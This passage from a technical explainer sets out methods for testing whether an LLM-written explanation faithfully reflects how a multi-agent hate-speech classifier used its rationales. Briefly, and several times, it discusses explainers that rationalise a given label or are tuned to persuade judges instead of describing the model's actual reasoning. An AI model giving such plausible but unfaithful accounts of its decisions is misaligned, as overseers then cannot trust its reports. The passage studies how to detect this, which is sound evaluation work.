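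Here p is the probability of the predicted label. Good evidence has high comprehensiveness, because p falls when it is removed, and low sufficiency, because p changes little when everything else is removed. The table gives both scores for the hostel post, with the weights renormalised after each removal.

| Rationales cited | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | −0.22 | 0.22 |
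| Target | 0.08 | −0.14 |
| Context | 0.08 | −0.31 |
| Target and context | 0.22 | −0.22 |

An explanation that cites only the wording rationale, which has the largest weight, does badly on both scores. The classifier is more confident without that rationale, and it would no longer classify the post as hateful if given that rationale alone.

Choosing one rationale at random would give an average comprehensiveness of −0.02 on this post, so 0.08 is better than chance. In the benchmark, which uses words instead of agents' rationales, attention had lower comprehensiveness than both gradients and LIME on all seven datasets. On a fact-checking dataset, attention scored 0.037, barely above the 0.034 for random word scores, while LIME scored 0.212.

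The same change in score also changes the probability less when the classifier is already confident and the probability is near 0 or 1. The later steps therefore use Δ.

### Changing the weights that the explainer receives

Next, the developer keeps the post, the rationales and the label the same and changes only the numbers in the explainer's prompt. For the hostel post, the versions could be:

| Version | Wording | Target | Context |
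|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Uniform weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled weights | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Sizes of contributions, rescaled | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Signed contributions | −0.12 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The uniform weights show which rationale the explainer favours when all rationales are weighted equally. If the true weights produce the same text, the weights probably had no effect on it. The shuffled weights are false, so an explainer that follows them will misdescribe the classifier, but this will also show that its text depends on the weights. The last two versions separate the benefit of better numbers from the benefit of knowing each rationale's direction.

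A person or another language model, without being told which version each text comes from, then records which rationale the text presents as most important and whether it describes that rationale as supporting the label. Overall similarity between texts is a poor substitute for this check. When Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed every sign and the whole order of importance in their tables, the narratives' similarity to human-written ones fell by only about 0.01 or less, from around 0.92, because the texts still discussed the same features in much the same words.

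Each version needs several runs. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues repeated each experiment four times because the output varied even with their models' randomness setting at zero. If the leading rationale differs between true and shuffled weights on 60% of posts, but also differs between two runs with the true weights on 15%, only the difference of 45 percentage points is evidence that the weights matter.

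### Comparing the explanation with the score changes

An explainer can follow its numbers closely and still be wrong about the classifier. The third step therefore tests whether the importance the text gives each rationale predicts the changes in score from the first step.

The counterfactual test, an older method, inserts a word into the input and checks whether the model's answer changes. If the answer changes but the explanation given for the new answer omits the word, the explanation fails. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, point out two weaknesses. An explanation that repeats the whole input can never fail. The test also counts a rise in a label's probability from 49% to 51% but not a rise from 1% to 49%, because only the first changes the answer.

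Their correlational counterfactual test measures the size of each change as the total variation distance,

TVD = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

where P(y) and Q(y) are the probabilities of label y before and after the edit, and the sum covers all labels. The final score is the correlation, over many edits, between the TVD and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word.

In one example, Llama 2 judged whether a text about "four horses" pulling a carriage supports the statement that the horses are scrawny. Inserting "joyous" before "horses" shifted the model's predicted probabilities by a total variation distance (TVD) of 0.7, and its new explanation was that the horses are joyous and so not scrawny. The explanation mentioned a word that had affected the prediction, which is some evidence that it was faithful.

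For example, suppose four edits have TVDs of 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0. If the explanations mention only the two most influential edits, the correlation is 0.97. If they mention only the edits with TVDs of 0.5 and 0.1, it is 0.24. If they mention all four, the correlation is undefined, so mentioning everything earns no credit.

In experiments by Siegel and colleagues, the correlation test ranked the datasets differently from the older test. With the largest Llama 2 model, explanations of commonsense questions failed the older test less often than explanations of sentence pairs (24.1% against 29.3%), but their correlation was much lower (0.083 against 0.411). The commonsense explanations repeated large parts of the question, so they mentioned influential and irrelevant words alike. An explainer that always summarises all three agents would have the same problem.

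*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) offers a simpler version that checks only whether the label changes. It gives similar results in the paper's experiments and works for classifiers that don't output probabilities. It would be useless for the hostel post, where no single removal changes the label.

For agents, the test should also include direction. The developer can code each explanation with a number Mᵢ for each rationale, such as 2 for main support, 1 for lesser support, 0 for no stated role and −1 for opposition, and then calculate

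r = corr(Mᵢ, Δᵢ)

With zeroing, the score changes for wording, target and context are −0.12, 0.45 and 0.40. An explanation based on the attention weights, with wording as the main support, target as a lesser one and context as irrelevant, has a correlation of −0.82 with these changes. The correlation is almost 1 for an explanation in which target and context support the label equally and wording counts against it.

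Three numbers from one post are weak evidence, so the developer needs to combine many posts. Combining them can create a misleading correlation if one agent usually matters most and the explainer always credits that agent. Subtracting each agent's average from both M and Δ removes this effect. The remaining correlation shows whether the credit the explainer gives an agent rises and falls with how much that agent mattered in each post.

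### Comparing with explainers that know less

Even after that adjustment, an explainer might use common sense to predict the score changes. The fourth step therefore adds two explainers that use the same language model. Both receive the post and the label, and one also receives the rationales, but neither receives the weights.

The important number is the difference in r between the full explainer and the one that lacks only the weights. If r is 0.60 for both, the weights have added nothing, even if 0.60 looks good. The comparison is most informative on posts where the classifier relied on a rationale that a person would not pick by common sense.

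*Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) creates deliberately poor explanations by giving the generator only one of its usual inputs, such as the label. A good measure of faithfulness should score these explanations lower. Developers could run a similar comparison on some existing systems with little work. For example, a developer could withhold the highlighted words from the explainer in *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification* and see whether the explanation changes.

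Another way to compare explainers is to ask how much each text helps an observer predict the classifier's output. The obvious difficulty is label leakage. An explanation that starts with "this post is hateful because" gives away the answer, whatever follows. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, divide explanations into a leaking group, where the observer can predict the label from the explanation alone, and a non-leaking group. In each group they calculate

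gain = accuracy(input and explanation) − accuracy(input only)

and their score, LAS, is the plain average of the two gains:

LAS = ½ (gain if leaking + gain if not leaking)

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak the label. In that group, the observer is right 76 times without the explanation and 80 times with it, a gain of 5 percentage points. In the other 20, the observer is right 14 times without the explanation and 12 times with it, a loss of 10 points. Overall accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, but LAS is −2.5. The explanations appear to help only because most of them reveal the label.

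Hase and colleagues used a language model, T5, as the observer. T5 could recover the label from about 85% of human-written explanations of commonsense answers and about 97% of those for sentence pairs, so the non-leaking group can be very small. As a check, three of the researchers took the observer's role on 600 examples. They agreed fairly well with T5 on leakage (a correlation of 0.53) but less on whether an explanation helped (0.29). Crowdworkers' ratings of explanation quality tracked leakage more closely than LAS, which is another reason not to rely on ratings.

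A high LAS score does not rule out rationalisation, because an explainer that only argues for the label it was given may also score well. On sentence pairs, a model that received its label as input and then explained it scored 4.3, the same as human-written explanations, though the margin of error was about 4 points. Explainers that received a label generally did better than those that did not.

A better task for the observer would be to predict which rationale's removal lowers the score most. The observer would always have the post, the rationales and the label, and the developer would compare the observer's accuracy with and without each explanation. An explanation would then gain no advantage by revealing the label.

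### Unnatural inputs

A common objection to removal tests is that they produce inputs unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so the change in score may reflect the missing slot as well as the missing evidence.

Replacement avoids much of this problem, because the classifier still receives three ordinary rationales. The developer can also filter out strange edits. Siegel and colleagues asked a language model which of their insertions made sense and kept the top 20%, though some incoherent sentences remained.

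Another option is activation patching, which swaps internal values between runs, much as CAuSE does in training. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) compares it with SHAP on a small Gemma model asked to pick the illogical one of two statements. When an edit changed the model's answer, SHAP gave the edited text the greater importance in only 12% of cases, compared with nearly 95% for activation patching. In a classifier of agents' rationales, the developer could replace the vector for one agent's rationale with the vector for the same agent's rationale about another post. The new vector would be realistic, but it might clash with the other two agents' vectors.

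If removal, replacement and patching all give the same ranking, unnatural inputs probably didn't cause it. If the rankings differ, the developer should report the disagreement rather than choose the most convenient result.

### Scores that reward keeping more evidence

Soft perturbation is meant to avoid abrupt deletions. It keeps each word's vector with a probability equal to the word's importance score and sets it to zero otherwise. But Huang and Chan found that this can favour methods whose scores are high on average, because those methods keep more of the text.

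In Huang and Chan's test on film reviews with Llama 3.1, random scores kept an average of 80 words, compared with 8 for a method called Value Zeroing. Random scores ranked second of eight methods on soft sufficiency, with 0.132, behind Huang and Chan's own method, which scored 0.138 and kept 62 words.

Their correction raises every score sᵢ to a power α, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share π of the text:

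(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of words. After this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both models tested. The correction did not remove every oddity, since random scores still slightly outscored raw attention on average comprehensiveness with Llama (0.779 to 0.768). Most methods also beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the text.

The bias could easily affect a comparison between agents' attention weights and other importance scores. Three attention weights sum to one, so soft perturbation would keep one rationale on average, while importance scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 would keep 2.4. With so few agents, the developer can test every combination instead of sampling at random, and compare only combinations of the same size.

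### Whether the tests measure faithfulness at all

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that most tests change a model's input and compare its outputs, so they show only whether the model's answers and explanations are consistent with each other. Consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could produce consistent answers and explanations through unrelated internal processes. When Parcalabescu and Frank ran several tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, the results differed widely.

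*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) tests faithfulness by having a model edit its own explanation to support a different answer, then answer the question again with the edited explanation as context. The original explanation counts as faithful if the answer changes as intended. Such a change shows that the edited explanation can influence the model's answer, but not that the original explanation described how the model reached its earlier answer.

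Parcalabescu and Frank's measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each part of the input contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. They present it as a step towards examining the model's internals, but they still call it a measure of self-consistency.

The objection applies less to this experiment, because the classifier and the explainer are separate. The developer can measure each rationale's contribution inside the classifier, and the measurement is exact if the classifier has a linear head. The developer can also change the weights that pass from one component to the other. The objection still applies to the agents, because a developer who can only edit a post and read the new rationale will learn whether the agent is consistent but not what happened inside it.

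There is also direct evidence that popular tests often fail. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created pairs of models that give the same answer for different reasons. For example, they edited one model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital. Both should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but an explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful only to the first model. A good test should score the faithful explanation higher than the unfaithful one, which random scores would do half the time.

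None of the measures tested beat 50% on all four tasks with both language models. Simulatability and a simple version of the counterfactual test scored between 0% and 8%. These figures understate how well the measures work, because a tie counts as a failure and yes-or-no measures often tie. Finer measurement helped a great deal. For example, one test replaces a model's written reasoning with dots. On fact-checking questions, it scored the faithful explanation higher in 0.8% of cases when it recorded only whether the answer changed, and in 82.4% when it recorded the change in probability. Some failures may also have come from the edits, which seem to have worked poorly on the analogy task.

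A developer could run a similar check on the agents' pipeline by building the pair of classifiers imagined in the first section, one reading only the target rationale and the other only the context rationale, and selecting posts that both label "hateful". The experiment should show that an explanation crediting the target rationale fits the first classifier and not the second. If it doesn't, its results for the real classifier are little evidence of whether the explanations are faithful.

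### Redundant agents

Removing redundant rationales one at a time can make each of them look useless, but removing them together reveals their effect. Suppose the score is 2 when the classifier has the target rationale, the context rationale or both, and 0 when it has neither. Each removal gives a Δ of 0, but removing both gives a Δ of 2. The difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects,

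Δ(both) − Δ(target) − Δ(context) = 2

shows that they can stand in for each other. Testing all eight combinations of three rationales will find every case of this kind. A faithful explanation would report that either analysis was enough. If it mentioned only one, the user might successfully dispute that analysis and still get the same label.

Masking evidence can misleadingly show no effect when other evidence can replace it. In *Learning to Seek Evidence*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that looks for signs of disease in chest X-rays and returns a region and a confidence score. When they masked the region the tool had chosen, its score did not fall, because it selected the next-best region.

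### An intervention on evidence an agent had used

Huang and colleagues then tested the whole system, in which a vision-language model acts as an agent. Unlike the agents in the hate speech example, this one both gathers evidence and makes the decision. It estimates the probability of a finding such as an enlarged heart, and can request outside evidence before answering. It used such evidence in 77 of 200 cases. In those cases, the researchers masked the image region linked to the evidence and ran the system again.

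They measured the effect with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth, where lower is better. The score rose from 0.441 to 0.470. They conclude that the region was causally important to the agent's decisions and was not chosen afterwards to justify them.

The test is a real intervention, and predictions in these cases were slightly less accurate on average after masking. But the paper reports no confidence interval for the increase in error and no comparison with masking another region of the same size. That comparison matters because, in the paper's separate test of the tool, much of the effect came from covering any part of the image. Masking random regions lowered the tool's score by 0.084, compared with 0.133 for regions that experts had marked.

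The Brier score also measures accuracy, not how much the agent relied on the region. Masking could change many predictions substantially but leave the average score the same if some improved and others got worse. The predictions were poor even before masking, since answering 50% every time would give a Brier score of 0.25.

It is also unclear what the masking removed. The 77 cases come from a version of the system whose evidence score the paper elsewhere describes as non-visual. If the score is non-visual, covering part of the image would not have changed it, and the masking must have affected the prediction some other way.

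Even a much larger effect would complete only part of the first step. The study did not vary what an explainer was told or check whether a written explanation predicted the effect of masking. A better version would mask the chosen region and a random region of the same size, then compare how much each mask changes the predicted probability.

### What evidence earns credit for an explanation

Wang's May 2026 position paper offers a standard for what such results justify. It distinguishes between predicting a decision, generating a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it. Each needs different evidence, and succeeding at the first two does not establish the third. The paper addresses human choices, so applying its standard to a classifier is an extension, but a classifier is easier to test because a developer can change its inputs and internal values at will.

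To earn credit for "decision explanation", researchers must name their target, rule out weaker alternatives, use evidence suited to that target, and limit the conclusion to the setting they tested. For example, to show that people chose a gamble because they are especially sensitive to losses, researchers might change whether the same outcome appears as a gain or a loss. Tracking eye movements would be better evidence for a claim about attention. Wang sets no universal score or threshold.

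The weaker alternatives include a good predictor paired with a separate explainer, a model that writes reasons after learning the outcome, and a model trained to produce reasons that judges find convincing. The explainers in the fourth step represent the first two. An explainer tuned on users' ratings would represent the third, and developers who collect such ratings should include one in the comparison.

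The hate speech classifier's explanations are meant to show how it used the rationales, and the score changes are the evidence for whether they do. That evidence might support the limited conclusion that, on English posts from one site, the explanations usually identify the rationale that contributed most. It would not show that the explanations reveal why the agents wrote those rationales, or that they would work as well with another classifier.

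### From results to verdicts

Before the experiment, the developer should decide how large a difference counts as a "yes" at each step. The verdicts below apply to the explainer with the true weights. If that explainer only reports misleading weights, but the version with signed contributions passes the last two steps, the developer can fix this by changing the numbers in the prompt.

| Do the weights match the sizes of the score changes? | Does the text follow the weights? | Does the text predict the score changes? | Does it predict them better than a text written without weights? | Verdict |
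|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | No | Yes or no | No | Rationalisation, even if it often names the right rationale |
| No | Yes | No | No | Accurate report of misleading weights |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Not faithful; the explainer probably gets the direction of some rationales wrong |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Faithful explanation of how the classifier used the rationales |
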